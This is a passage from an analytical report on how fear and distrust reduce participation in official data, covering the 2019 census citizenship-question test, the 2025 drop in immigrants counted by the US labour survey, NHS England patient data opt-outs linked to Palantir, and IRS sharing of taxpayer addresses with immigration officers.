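Respondents identified 12.0% of people as Hispanic on the ordinary form and 11.4% on the form with the citizenship question. A statistician with only the second set of forms would have underestimated the Hispanic share by about a further 5%, even though both samples came from the same population. Some respondents may have described Hispanic relatives as non-Hispanic, but the other evidence makes it more likely that they left them off the form. Such omissions can be harder to correct than an unreturned form, because a form that leaves out a cousin may look complete, in which case no enumerator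 follows it up.

### A test during a court fight

The dispute over the question may have affected the test in ways that randomisation could not correct, because people in both halves had heard the same news. If the 2018 announcement had frightened some immigrants away from census forms, they would have ignored whichever version they received, and the difference between the two response rates would not have reflected their absence. Santos, then at the Urban Institute, raised this objection in 2019.

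Brown and Heggeness looked for signs of such a withdrawal in the American Community Survey. Self-response among ITIN households fell from 25.4% in 2016 to 24.6% in 2019, which they consider weak support at best. However, the survey already included a citizenship question, so the people most afraid of it may have stopped responding long before 2016. A randomised test can measure how much a question reduces response at the existing level of trust, but if trust has already collapsed, there are few people left for the question to deter.

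The dispute could also have shifted the result in other directions. The administration's retreat on July 2 may have calmed people who would otherwise have refused the form in protest. The bureau warned, in a statement quoted by MPR News, that public opinion may have influenced how people responded, and that the results might not apply to the 2020 census if opinion had changed by then.

The 2019 test also had no advertising campaign, no local organisations encouraging people to respond and little news coverage of its own. Of the addresses that received the ordinary form, 51.7% responded in the test and 60.0% responded to the real census over the same number of days. A campaign might have reassured frightened households, but if the real census had included the question, opponents might equally have called for a boycott.

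The effect on people without legal status was probably larger than the ITIN figures suggest. ITIN holders have given their names and addresses to the tax authority, so they probably fear the government less than people who avoid it entirely. Brown and Heggeness cite research that found 4.5 million people in government records in 2020 with neither a Social Security number nor an ITIN, most of them noncitizens, but could not use those records in their study. About a fifth of the test addresses matched no one in the records they did have. The response rate at these addresses was about 24% for each version of the form, but the group probably includes many empty homes as well as people who avoid officials.

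The test had no visits from enumerators, so it also could not show how many of the lost households a real census would have recovered. A family that threw away the form because it feared the government might not open the door to a government employee.

### The 2026 Census Test

In 2026, the bureau again sent a test form that asked about citizenship, but this time every household in the test received the question. Without a comparison group, the results cannot show how much the question lowered response.

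According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Census Test* (2026), the Census Bureau originally planned to use the short census form at six sites and in a nationally representative sample, with replies online, by phone or by mail. In February, it cut the test to about 155,000 addresses around Huntsville, Alabama, and Spartanburg, South Carolina, and replaced the short form with the full American Community Survey questionnaire. The bureau's *2026 Census Test* page says that households could respond online only in English and that answering took about 40 minutes.

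A low response rate could therefore have many causes. *Confusion and suspicion over 2026 census test questions in South Carolina city* (Schneider, 2026) describes complaints that Spartanburg residents posted on the neighbourhood site Nextdoor. Several objected to questions about their mortgage or health, and one man thought the test was a scam. People with limited English, including many of the immigrants most likely to fear the citizenship question, could not easily complete the online form.

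The test could still show whether postal workers can do the job of enumerators. This was one of its two main purposes; the other was to improve fieldwork and training. But the postal workers' performance may be difficult to judge. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Oversight Issues Observed During the 2026 Census Test* (2026) found that supervisors in Spartanburg could not see the notes or working hours of the 20 mail carriers who collected answers on their delivery routes. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, warned in June that the bureau might settle the design of the 2030 census without evidence on some of its features.

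The test ended on August 31, and no response rates appear to be public yet. The bureau did not answer when Schneider asked for them in September, and the inspector general has yet to publish a full evaluation.

The rule proposed in September may lead the bureau to ask about immigration status as well as citizenship. KUNR reported in 2025 that the bureau's researchers had not yet tested such a question for the census. The bureau could compare forms with and without the question at its dress rehearsal, planned for 2028, but would then have little time to act on the result.

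## Noncitizens missing from the US labour survey in 2025

Between January and November 2025, the estimated number of adult immigrants in the United States fell by almost two million. The estimate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. Researchers disagree about how many of these people had left the country and how many had stayed but stopped answering the survey. The Census Bureau isolated the effect of the citizenship question in 2019 by randomising who saw it, but this method could not be used for the immigration arrests and deportations of 2025. Both sides therefore rely on the survey's own files and on indirect evidence such as job growth.

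### The long fall in response

The Census Bureau runs the Current Population Survey (CPS) for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). According to the BLS's *CPS Response Rates*, interviewers try to reach about 60,000 households a month and ask about the work and job searches of everyone aged 15 or over. Each household gives four monthly interviews, has eight months off and then gives four more. The first interview is usually in person and most of the others are by telephone. Unlike the census, the survey is voluntary.

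The survey's response rate fell from 90% in 2013 to 82% in February 2020, according to *More than Missing Data*, an analysis by Miller and Pitts for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. It dropped to about 70% early in the pandemic, recovered to 79% by September 2020, and then fell by more than two percentage points a year, about twice as fast as before the pandemic. It reached a record low of 64% in November 2025, according to *Threats to Headline Economic Statistics*, a paper by Johnson (2026) for the Brookings Institution. By February 2026 it had recovered to about 66%, still three points lower than in September 2025.

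Most of this decline came before 2025, so fear of the second Trump administration cannot be the main cause. Response rates for labour surveys have also fallen in other rich countries. In Britain the rate dropped below 20%, and the statistics office suspended its standard figures for several months from October 2023.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists privacy concerns among the main reasons for nonresponse, along with difficulty reaching people and people being unavailable when contacted. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* adds the time that surveys take, and suggests that people may have become more reluctant to talk to strangers. Johnson reports that the Census Bureau lost 15% of its staff between 2024 and January 2026, but does not estimate how this affected response. In November 2026 the Census Bureau still described a steady decline in response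 across its household surveys, with interviewers needing more contacts to fill each sample (Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026)). It plans to let people answer the CPS online from 2027, but the GAO warns that funding constraints may delay this.

The government shutdown in autumn 2025 shows how much response can depend on routine administration. The bureau cancelled the October survey and sent no advance letters before the November one, so many households first heard of the survey when an interviewer knocked on the door. The response rate fell by almost five percentage points between September and November. The letters resumed in December, but Miller and Pitts found that in 12 of 13 comparisons up to February, households that joined after the shutdown still responded less than the earlier trend predicted. Households that joined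 before the shutdown were unusually cooperative, which hid the problem in the overall rate, but the last of them will leave the sample by January 2027.

### Why the unemployment rate can survive low response

The compilation of 59 studies that the National Research Council cited was a 2008 meta-analysis by Groves and Peytcheva. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also cites it in telling users that response rates are a poor guide to nonresponse bias, and Johnson largely agrees. Federal guidelines call for agencies to look for bias whenever response to a survey falls below 80%, and several of the resulting studies found little. Johnson also cites a 2025 presentation in which West suggested that bias may not appear until response falls below 30%.

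A fixed threshold like this is hard to reconcile with Bethlehem's formula, in which bias depends on who drops out as well as how many. One of Johnson's own examples shows bias at response rates far above 30%. In 2025 Bee and Rothbaum linked CPS households to tax data and found no bias in reported incomes before the pandemic, but since 2020 nonresponse has pushed the survey's income estimates too high. Miller and Pitts cite a study by Cai and Baker in which people without work were more likely to be missing from later interviews, which would make the published unemployment rate slightly too low.

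The Bureau of Labor Statistics maintains that its estimates remain reliable, and losing some noncitizens from the survey would have little effect on the unemployment rate. Noncitizens made up about 7% of respondents in January 2025. If their unemployment rate were two points higher than everyone else's and a tenth of them disappeared from the survey, the national rate would change by less than 0.02 points. The estimated number of immigrants in the country is much more vulnerable to error, because it is a count of the people who may be disappearing from the survey.

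### How fixed population totals create extra natives

*What Is Affecting the CPS Data* (2025), by two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the fullest account of what happened. Its figures cover people aged 16 and over who are not in the armed forces or in institutions such as prisons. It defines immigrants as people who were not US citizens at birth, and natives as everyone else. Between January and November 2025, the estimated number of immigrants fell by 1.86 million, from 50.40 million to 48.54 million, while the estimated number of natives rose from 222.3 million to 226.1 million.

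| Group | Respondents in January 2025 | Change in respondents by November | Change in estimated population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natives | 68,069 | −6.2% | +3.80 million |
| Naturalised immigrants | 6,142 | −5.6% | +0.36 million |
| Noncitizens | 5,867 | −16.6% | −2.22 million |

The rise in natives is not believable. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for Congress, had expected an increase of about 1 million over the year. By the summer, the survey already showed 3 million more native adults than in January. An article in the Washington Monthly (2025) pointed out the problem at the time. It implied that a real increase of this size would have required something like a baby boom 16 years earlier or a medical discovery that stopped people from dying.

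The survey's weights explain this. In January the average respondent represented about 3,400 people. Every month the Census Bureau adjusts the weights so that the totals for each age group, sex, race and Hispanic origin match projections it made in advance. It makes no such projections for citizenship or country of birth, so no adjustment keeps the balance between immigrants and natives correct.

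Suppose that 1,000 Hispanic respondents, 700 natives and 300 immigrants, represent a projected one million Hispanic people, so that each stands for 1,000. If 60 of the immigrants drop out, the remaining 940 respondents still represent one million people, so each now stands for about 1,064. The estimate for immigrants falls from 300,000 to about 255,000, and the estimate for natives rises from 700,000 to about 745,000, even though the number of native respondents hasn't changed.

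The National Foundation for American Policy's *U.S. Labor Force Analysis* (2026) found that the weights on Hispanic respondents rose by 8.1% between January and December 2025, for natives and immigrants alike. The total number of native respondents fell by 6.2%, but by November each represented about 8% more people than in January, which is how the estimate for natives could rise by 3.8 million.

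The projections were also out of date. Edelberg, Foote and colleagues explain in *Measuring the 2020s Immigration Surge and Decline* (2026) that the bureau published them in December 2024, using survey data from 2023, and assumed that net immigration would be somewhat above its level before the surge of the early 2020s. The CPS uses these monthly projections without revising them, so its weights added up to a population that included people who, on almost any estimate, had never arrived.

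This mechanism explains the extra natives but not where the missing immigrants went. If the 60 people in the example had moved to Mexico, the remaining 940 would still have been weighted to add up to a million, and the false natives would still have appeared. Both sides accept that the native figures are distorted, but they disagree about what happened to the missing immigrants.

### What job growth implied

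If noncitizens had dropped out of the survey at the same rate as natives, about 610 more of them would have responded in November. To judge how many had really left the country, the St. Louis Fed used a survey of employers, which does not depend on immigrants' willingness to talk to the government.

The St. Louis Fed started with the jobs that employers added between January and November. It scaled this figure up, since employment in the CPS runs about 2.6% higher than in the employers' survey, partly because the two treat self-employed people differently. It then estimated how many of the jobs natives would have filled, assuming their number grew by 1 million, as the CBO had forecast, and 59% of them worked. Subtracting these jobs from the total gives the change in jobs held by immigrants, and dividing that by 63.5%, the share of immigrants who work, gives the change in the number of immigrants.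 The second column repeats the calculation with a lower job count, because Federal Reserve staff believed the official figure was too high.

| Step | Official job count | Federal Reserve staff's count |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs added, according to employers | 499,000 | 187,000 |
| Scaled up by 2.6% | 512,000 | 192,000 |
| Jobs filled by 1 million more natives (59%) | 590,000 | 590,000 |
| Change in jobs held by immigrants | −78,000 | −398,000 |
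| Change in number of immigrants (divided by 63.5%) | −123,000 | −627,000 |

If this is right, between 1.2 million and 1.7 million of the 1.86 million missing immigrants were still in the country.

The result is sensitive to the assumption that natives were as likely to work at the end of the period as at the start. With 222 million natives, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the share who work would mean another 222,000 jobs for natives, and so about 350,000 fewer immigrants. For the whole 1.86 million to have left, the share of natives in work would have had to rise by between a third and half of a percentage point. The share seems to have fallen instead. The National Foundation for American Policy (2026) reported in February that natives' unemployment rate had risen from 4.3% to 4.7% in a year, while the share either working or looking for work had fallen from 61.4% to 61.2%.

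The St. Louis Fed also found that the extra loss of noncitizens was much more pronounced among households in their first four interviews. Losses among noncitizens in their second round of interviews were closer to everyone else's. People who leave the country should disappear from both rounds, so this pattern suggests reluctance among those who did not yet know the survey. The evidence is suggestive at best, because new households had also received no letter in November. The missing letter may have mattered more to noncitizens who were afraid of officials at the door, in which case the November figures cannot separate the effects of the shutdown from those of the fear of enforcement. But the shutdown cannot be the whole explanation, since the estimate had already fallen steeply by July.

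### The case that the immigrants really left

The Center for Immigration Studies (CIS), a think tank that favours lower immigration, had started the argument in August 2025 with *Overall Foreign-Born Population Down 2.2 Million January to July*. The report used the CPS to estimate the fall in the number of immigrants of all ages, and attributed about 1.6 million of it to illegal immigrants. It warned that immigrants might have become more reluctant to take part in the survey or to say that they were born abroad. After critics took up that possibility, Camarota and Zeigler (2025), in *Why the Decline in the Foreign-Born in the Monthly Household Survey*, gave CIS's reasons for believing that most or all of the decline was real.

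They first pointed out that the estimate was lower in every month after January, so one bad sample could not explain it. They added that the same survey had picked up the huge growth in immigration over the previous four years. The persistence is good evidence against chance, but lasting fear would also produce a lasting decline. The survey's record on the earlier growth is also less reassuring than it seems. Marginal Revolution's *Are we overestimating the foreign-born population by about 2 million?* (2024) quotes a Chicago Fed study that found unusual movements in the survey's weights and concluded that the estimates of immigrants at that time were probably too high.

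Camarota and Zeigler then pointed out that the response rate had not suddenly dropped. By July it was only 0.6% below the earlier trend, which they did not consider large. But if a tenth of noncitizens stopped answering and nobody else changed, the number of respondents would fall by only about 0.7%. As in the 2019 test, a serious loss in a small group would barely change the overall rate.

In August the response rate jumped, but the estimated number of immigrants stayed the same. Camarota and Zeigler took this as a sign that the two were unconnected. Their endnotes show that the number of immigrants interviewed rose that month from 11,600 to 12,259. The weights scale every sample to the same projected total, so the estimate depends on immigrants' share of the respondents, which need not change if everyone responds more readily.

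A stronger argument is that skipped questions about country of birth and citizenship did not become more common. If fear were spreading, more people should have refused to answer, and the Census Bureau would have had to fill in more of these answers itself. Camarota and Zeigler found that the share it filled in was low and stable from January to August, even among households new to the survey. This deserves some weight because worried people in the census studies often left questions blank.

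Frightened immigrants could have escaped this check in two ways. They could have refused the whole interview, which is easier in a voluntary survey than in a compulsory census, or they could have said they were born in the United States. The CPS does not ask people who give that answer about their citizenship, so a false birthplace would leave no missing citizenship answer to fill in. Newsday reports that immigrants appear to have become less willing to say they were born abroad, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

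Camarota and Zeigler also looked at households in their first month of the survey, where reluctance should be greatest, and found only a modest fall in immigrant respondents between January and August. The St. Louis Fed's finding suggests the opposite, but it covers only noncitizens, includes their first four interviews, and runs to November. Both findings could be correct, particularly if reluctance grew during the autumn.

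Another argument concerned the survey's weights, which relied on projections for 2025 that assumed steady growth among Hispanic and Asian people. Because many of them are immigrants, the weights should have pushed the estimate of immigrants up, but it fell. This shows that the weights did not cause the decline, but it does not rule out nonresponse as the cause, because the weights would have pushed the estimate up in that case too.

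Camarota and Zeigler also cited evidence from outside the survey. Employers added 171,000 jobs a month in late 2024 but only 27,000 a month between May and August 2025. More people were quitting jobs in construction, restaurants and hotels, and newspapers had carried many stories about immigrants going home. All of this is consistent with many immigrants leaving, but slower job growth could also reflect fewer new arrivals, and people who quit a restaurant job have not necessarily left the country.

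Their argument that employers' figures miss people who work off the books was stronger. They estimated that 290,000 such immigrants had stopped working by July, but this assumes that the decline in the CPS was real, which is the point in dispute. Even if the St. Louis Fed had subtracted all 290,000 from its job counts, the implied fall in the number of immigrants would have been between about 580,000 and 1.08 million, well short of 1.86 million.

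Camarota and Zeigler conceded that they could not rule out that a large share of the decline came from the survey's failure to reach immigrants.

### The 2026 reweighting and other estimates

The Census Bureau updates the population totals used to weight the survey every January. In 2026 the shutdown delayed the new weights until March, and they reduced the estimated decline in immigrants. In *Immigrant Population Down, but Maybe Less than We Thought*, Camarota (2026) calculated that there were 1.1 million fewer immigrants aged 16 and over in February 2026 than in January 2025. Camarota doubted the new weights too, because the estimates behind them assumed that illegal immigrants had not left in large numbers.

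*The Employment Effects of Immigration Enforcement*, a later American Affairs article by writers from the Center, puts the fall among immigrants of all ages at 1.3 million by February and accepts that the July figure might have been an overstatement. It argues that the decline must have been real all along because it still appeared after the reweighting. But the new totals, like the old ones, cover age, sex, race and Hispanic origin and leave out country of birth. If noncitizens were still avoiding the survey in February, the new weights could not have corrected for their absence. The comparison also uses the old weights for one figure and the new weights for the other, so some of the change may come from the switch.

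Estimates that rely more on administrative records suggest a much smaller fall. In *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows in 2025 and 2026*, Edelberg, Veuger and Watson (2026) added up arrivals, removals and voluntary departures, and estimated that between 10,000 and 295,000 more people left the country in 2025 than entered it. The CBO estimated a net gain of 408,000 for the same year, partly because it assumed fewer deportations, according to Kolko's *Four takeaways from the new Census population estimates*. None of these figures is directly comparable with the CPS because, as the Center for Immigration Studies (2026) points out, migration figures leave out deaths, which also reduce the number of immigrants. In a group of 50 million, deaths probably number several hundred thousand a year. Including them would narrow the gap with the CPS considerably but not close it.

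The Census Bureau's own estimate is a less useful check. It shows a net gain of about 1.3 million people in the year to mid-2025, but half of that year fell under the previous administration. The estimate also depends heavily on the American Community Survey, which some frightened immigrants may avoid too, even though the law requires them to answer it.

Records are weakest on departures. Economists at the Dallas Fed estimate entries and exits of unauthorised immigrants from border encounters and immigration court cases, but someone who drives to Mexico may not appear in either. The Daily Herald reports that official figures for 2025 may not show precisely how many people left, and that the State Department has stopped publishing the number of visas it issues. The survey does not fill this gap because it measures only how many immigrants are present, which does not distinguish a fall in arrivals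 from a rise in departures.

There is no response rate for immigrants either, because the bureau does not ask people who refuse where they were born. Researchers could estimate one by matching the sampled addresses to government records, as Brown and Heggeness did for the 2019 test. Until someone does this, the evidence supports only that immigration fell very sharply in 2025, that the number of immigrants probably fell too, and that the CPS exaggerated the fall, perhaps severalfold. It is reasonable to infer from the timing and from who went missing that fear caused the missing interviews, but nobody has asked the people who stopped answering why they stopped.

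### Nonresponse presented as departures

People who used the figures left out much of this uncertainty. The Pew Research Center, which also used Census Bureau data, estimated that the immigrant population had shrunk by more than a million by June 2025 and said that lower response among immigrants had contributed to the decline (Fox LA's *Immigrant population in the US declining, data shows*). A year later Welborn (2026), in *Measurable and Stunning 18-Month Decline in Number of Foreign Born*, announced a historic drop of 2.9 million. The following month Bier (2026), in *US Immigrant Share Growing at the Slowest Pace Since the 1960s*, described immigrants' share of the population as still growing. The two may have been describing different periods, but a reader who saw only the headlines could not have told whether the country was gaining or losing immigrants.

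Writers can also cite an assumption as if it were a finding. In March 2026 Camarota wrote that the St. Louis Fed had estimated a gain of 590,000 jobs for natives, and called this good news if correct. The St. Louis Fed had taken the CBO's forecast of 1 million more natives and assumed that 59% of them would work, without measuring any gain in jobs.

The American Affairs article used the decline to argue that the administration's enforcement had reduced the illegal population and that opponents had been wrong to call illegal immigration inevitable. Its method for counting illegal immigrants is especially vulnerable to nonresponse because it takes the total number of immigrants in the survey and subtracts the number of legal immigrants, which is known fairly well from other sources. Any immigrants missing from the survey therefore reduce the illegal total one for one, even if they are legal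 residents who were afraid to answer. Analysts can add an allowance for nonresponse, but if they keep it constant while nonresponse rises, the extra missing people still look like departures.

Enforcement that frightens immigrants away from the survey will therefore appear to have removed more of them from the country than it did. A chatbot company could benefit from the same error if its users became too frightened to report harm, because fewer reports would look like less harm.

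## Patients withdrawing their health records in England

Patients in England who object to the wider use of their health records have to register the objection, so the National Health Service (NHS) can count them every week. By May 31, 2026, 5.62% of patients, or about 3.5 million people, had done so. This count is a poor guide to how many people distrust the NHS with their data.

### What the opt-out blocks

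The NHS creates health records to treat patients, but also lets researchers and planners use them. Since May 2018, patients have been able to refuse this through the national data opt-out. It keeps their confidential information out of research and planning, but the doctors and nurses who treat them can still see it. Patients can opt out through an app, online, or by phone, email or post, and can change their minds at any time, according to the NHS's *National Data Opt-Out* page. If they do nothing, their information can be used. The opt-out has exceptions, including the national register of cancers and rare diseases, which has its own opt-out.

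The national opt-out also does not currently cover products in the Federated Data Platform, software that connects records in different NHS systems. Hospitals can use it to schedule operations, for example. In 2023 NHS England, which runs the platform nationally, gave the contract to a group of companies led by Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Campaigners object to Palantir's work for US immigration enforcement and the Israeli military. Powell (2026) explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* that each hospital trust controls the data in its own copy of the platform. Local NHS bodies remove names and NHS numbers before they share data with the national copy.

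The Department of Health and Social Care (2026) told Parliament in June that the opt-out does not apply because most of the platform's products use data for patients' own care. If a product used data for a purpose the opt-out covers, whoever controlled the data would have to apply the opt-out. In July 2025 the department had also said that the national copy does not use confidential patient information. Critics reply that records without names are still personal data. For now, a patient who opts out to avoid Palantir withholds their records from medical researchers but not from Palantir's software.

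### Opt-outs after care.data and the 2021 scheme

Two earlier plans to pool patient records failed after the public objected. Care.data, in 2014, would have created a national database. General Practice Data for Planning and Research, which the government launched on May 12, 2021, would have gathered records from general practitioners (GPs), England's family doctors. The counts below come from the official dashboard, *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024), and *Opt out rates over time* (2026), a briefing by medConfidential, a group that campaigns for medical privacy.

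| Date | Opt-outs | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, first figures after care.data | 1.23 million | 2.2% |
| July 2018 | 1.60 million | about 2.7% |
| End of May 2021 | 1.68 million | 2.77% |
| End of June 2021 | 3.02 million | 4.97% |
| November 2021 | about 3.3 million | 5.39% |
| End of May 2026 | about 3.5 million | 5.62% |

Some early opt-outs may not have been the patients' own choice. Tazare and colleagues cite research on 2017 data suggesting that a few practices had opted patients out by default. medConfidential doubts this, because the NHS wrote to everyone with an opt-out in 2018 and the total kept rising afterwards. If many people had been surprised to learn they were opted out, some would presumably have cancelled.

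The 2021 scheme almost certainly caused that year's jump. The total number of opt-outs had grown by only 80,000 in almost three years, then grew by 1.34 million in a single month, around the deadline for objections and while campaigners were urging people to opt out. In July a minister abandoned the fixed start date in a letter to GPs, *GP Data for Planning and Research* (Churchill, 2021).

Only the Type 1 opt-out, which is separate from the national opt-out, would have stopped patients' records from leaving their GP practice. medConfidential calculates that Type 1 opt-outs rose by about a quarter, from 2.59% of patients to 3.3%. Patients had to hand in a paper form, and medConfidential complains that NHS England did not direct people to it. National opt-outs, which people could register online, almost doubled. The number of people who withdraw therefore depends on how easy the form is to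 find and complete, as well as on how many object.

Few of the patients who opted out in 2021 seem to have opted back in after the government shelved the plan. The national opt-out rate was 5.40% in January 2024, almost exactly the same as in November 2021. Interviewers for the labour survey can regain a lost household by visiting again, but an NHS opt-out lasts until the patient cancels it.

### Palantir and the 60,000 new opt-outs

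In July 2026 the House of Commons Health and Social Care Committee told the government to drop Palantir's platform when the contract allowed. James Frith, the minister for health innovation, replied in a letter dated August 21, *Correspondence from Minister Frith* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*, Frith feared that patients who distrust the company would let the NHS use less of their data. He reported that national opt-outs had risen by about 60,000 over the previous four months, and by about 20,000 when NHS England announced the platform in 2023.

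The 60,000 opt-outs added less than 2% to the total and amounted to about 0.1% of England's population of roughly 57 million. In June 2021, patients registered that many every day and a half. Frith made the same comparison but reportedly put the opt-out rate before the 2021 scheme at below 1%, when it was almost 2.8%. This error makes the 2021 reaction look larger and the recent one smaller by comparison. Still, 15,000 opt-outs a month is more than six times the average pace between 2018 and May 2021, so something probably changed.

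Timing alone cannot show that Palantir was the cause, because patients had other reasons to worry in the same months. The government was introducing a law to create a single record for each patient, and UK Biobank, a large medical research database, was in the news. The NHS publishes weekly opt-out counts for every GP practice, so researchers could check whether the numbers jumped after particular stories. But stories about different subjects may have appeared in the same week, and the whole country saw them.

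Frith attributed the rise to media interest rather than to anything the programme had done, but the two are difficult to separate. In June the National Data Guardian (2026), an independent adviser on health data, disclosed that some contractors' staff could see identifiable patient information in part of the platform. NHS England's privacy assessment had said that only NHS staff could. NHS England apologised for the error in July but maintained that the access was necessary for technical work. So some of the bad publicity was about an inaccurate promise, which gave patients a good reason to trust NHS England less, whatever they thought of Palantir.

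Understanding Patient Data's *UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* (2026) provides better evidence about Palantir's part in opt-outs. It surveyed 1,279 people aged 16 and over in May. Respondents who remembered a news story said whether it had made them more likely to opt out, or to stay opted out.

| Subject of the story | Remembered it | More likely to opt out | Not more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
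| Palantir | 33% | 41% | 29% |
| UK Biobank | 31% | 29% | 32% |
| Single patient record | 40% | 30% | 37% |

The stories about Palantir were the only ones for which significantly more people answered yes than no. This suggests that Palantir contributed to the rise, but far fewer people opted out than the answers suggested. If 41% of the third who remembered the stories became more likely to opt out, that is about one person in seven, whereas the 60,000 new opt-outs amount to about one person in a thousand.

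Some people who distrust Palantir have protested without opting out of research. Stanciuc (2026), in *Palantir NHS data platform*, reports that more than 44,000 people had filed legal objections to the platform's use of their records by the end of September. These objections rely on a right in data protection law that is separate from the national opt-out. A health charity said that another campaign had led to more than 85,000 complaints to hospitals. The two groups may overlap, but the figures suggest that the opt-out count misses much of the opposition to Palantir.

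### Why people who opt out may still trust the NHS

Opting out does not appear to measure distrust in the NHS's protections. Understanding Patient Data found that 64% of respondents who said they had opted out were confident that the NHS has strong protections for their data, compared with 52% of all respondents. Since the 52% includes those who said they had opted out, the figure for everyone else must have been about 48%.

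Mayer's distinction between privacy and confidentiality offers one explanation. A patient may be confident that the NHS will keep their record secret and still want to decide whether a drug company can study it. Understanding Patient Data similarly concludes that opting out reflects caution and a desire for control more than outright opposition. Opting out could also make people more confident, because they believe their data are no longer being shared.

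The finding may be weak evidence about people who actually opted out, because most of these respondents probably had not. About 27% of those surveyed thought they had opted out, roughly five times the official rate in England. That is about 345 respondents, of whom only about 72 would have opted out if the official rate applied to the whole sample. The group's 64% figure for confidence could arise even if none of those 72 were confident, as long as 81% of the mistaken respondents were. That is unlikely, but the survey cannot show how confident the people who had actually opted out were.

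Another result suggests that the two groups differ. Women in the survey were less likely than men to say they had opted out, whereas official figures show that women opt out more often. Respondents may have confused the national opt-out with one of the NHS's other data choices, which the NHS's own *Cohort 3 the opt out landscape and patient choice* describes as complex and confusing. More than a third of respondents did not know they could opt out.

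medConfidential sees the mistaken respondents as people who want to be out of the data and would be unhappy to learn that they are still in it. If they all registered, the opt-out rate would rise from under 6% to more than a quarter. A low count can therefore reflect ignorance of the choice as much as trust in the NHS.

### Which patients are missing from research

People who opt out are hard to compare with everyone else, because the opt-out removes the records that would show the differences. Tazare and colleagues could use only published totals by age, sex and place. In June 2021, 6.4% of people in their thirties had opted out, compared with 1.4% of children under ten and 2.8% of people aged 90 or over. The rate was 5.5% for women and 4.4% for men. It ranged from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham, but was not clearly related to how poor an area was.

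The research on 2017 data found that Black people opted out more than white or Asian people, but Tazare and colleagues could not check whether this was still true because the NHS's published figures do not include ethnicity. They also cite a survey in which people who had experienced mental illness tended to be more willing to share their records. This is some evidence against the fear that patients with the most sensitive histories are the first to opt out, although this survey also measured what people said rather than whether they opted out.

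Studies of one large database of GP records, the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), found that it broadly matched the UK population by age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation up to May 2021. National opt-outs have roughly doubled since then. With 5.6% of records missing, the maximum bias in any average under Bethlehem's formula is about 0.24 standard deviations, compared with about 0.8 for a survey with 60% response. This maximum is reassuring for common conditions but not for rare ones, because the missing 5.6% could in principle include everyone with a rare disease.

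Opt-outs do little harm to research if they are random. Tazare and colleagues considered a study of 10 million adults with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a rare cancer. If 5% of people opted out at random, that chance would fall to 78%, and if 20% did, it would fall to 71%.

Opt-outs related to people's health are more dangerous, because they can make two unrelated conditions appear linked. Tazare and colleagues showed this with simulated patients, 10% of whom had anxiety and 1% a cancer unrelated to it. If 5% of the people with neither condition opt out, 10% of those with one condition and 30% of those with both, the overall opt-out rate is 5.6%, about the same as the real rate. But in the records that remain, people with anxiety appear to have 18% lower odds of the cancer. Weighting by age and sex would not remove the error, and a researcher without the missing records could not measure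 it.

### Opt-out compared with opt-in

An opt-in system, which would use only the records of people who agreed, would probably lose far more records than the present opt-out system. It would leave out people who have never heard of the choice, whose records are now included by default. In the May survey, 57% of respondents did not know that they could opt out or were unsure.

medConfidential cites polling in which almost half of people said they would opt out once they had heard a neutral description of the current rules, up from about 40% in 2014. If half of all patients joined an opt-in system, the limit on the bias would rise to one standard deviation, about four times the present one. The actual bias could be much smaller, but the people who failed to join would include patients too ill to fill in a form, so their absence might well be related to their health.

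Type 1 opt-outs show how much the number of people opting out can depend on how they are asked, although this evidence does not compare the two systems directly. According to medConfidential, fewer than ten GP practices account for a tenth of all Type 1 opt-outs in England. These practices generally ask new patients directly about the opt-out, which the national registration form does not do, and some may have recorded an opt-out when a patient gave no answer. Chatbot companies make a similar decision when they choose whether to use conversations by default.

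The opt-out system keeps more records than an opt-in system would, partly because many patients do not know they have a choice. Publicity can therefore lead more patients to withdraw their records, as in 2021, when a campaign told people about the opt-out and gave them a reason to use it.

### Losses to other users of the data

When a patient opts out because of Palantir, other users of NHS data lose information. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD) receives no new data about that patient, according to an answer to Parliament in Parallel Parliament's *General Practitioners*. In the NHS's *What we discovered when designing an opt out service*, staff wrote that the growing number of opt-outs had created gaps in the data they use to plan services.

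medConfidential argues that researchers exaggerate the harm. It points out that England's cancer registry predicted disaster from the national opt-out and that none followed. This is a weak example, because the national opt-out does not apply to the registry's data. The group has a better point when it says that warnings of damage are always hypothetical. It adds that projects that look for damage and find none rarely publish the result, though damage would be hard to detect without the missing records. A further 60,000 opt-outs probably make little difference to most studies, but another month like June 2021 could make a serious one.

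In October 2026 the National Data Guardian advised Frith to give public and professional trust "substantial weight" when judging suppliers of health data systems (*NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP*, 2026). In November Frith told MPs that Palantir's contract would run until 2029 and that the government would start looking for a successor in late 2027. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid again (Stan, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, 2026). Even if another company wins the contract, patients who opted out over Palantir may never opt back in, just as most of those who opted out in 2021 seem to have stayed out after the government shelved the plan they objected to.

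## Tax returns and crime reports when people fear the authorities

The English patients who opted out in 2021 objected to a plan that the government then shelved, but the change of use that immigrant taxpayers feared in the United States did happen. In August 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, gave immigration officers the last known addresses of 47,289 people. Tax returns should therefore show how a broken promise affects participation, but the IRS does not appear to have published the figures needed to measure this. Researchers know more about crime reports, which victims and witnesses may also withhold if they fear the authorities.

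### How taxpayers' addresses reached immigration officers

Immigrants without legal status can owe federal tax, and many file with an ITIN, the tax number for people who cannot get a Social Security number. About 5 million ITINs were active in October 2025, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's audit *Assessment of the IRS's Individual Taxpayer Identification Number Program* (2026). Some ITIN holders are foreign investors or students who are in the country legally.

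The IRS had long encouraged immigrants without legal status to file tax returns. Brookings quotes the agency's assurance that it had "strong processes in place to protect the confidentiality of taxpayer information", including returns filed with ITINs. Filing also benefited immigrants, because a record of paying tax can support an application for permanent residence.

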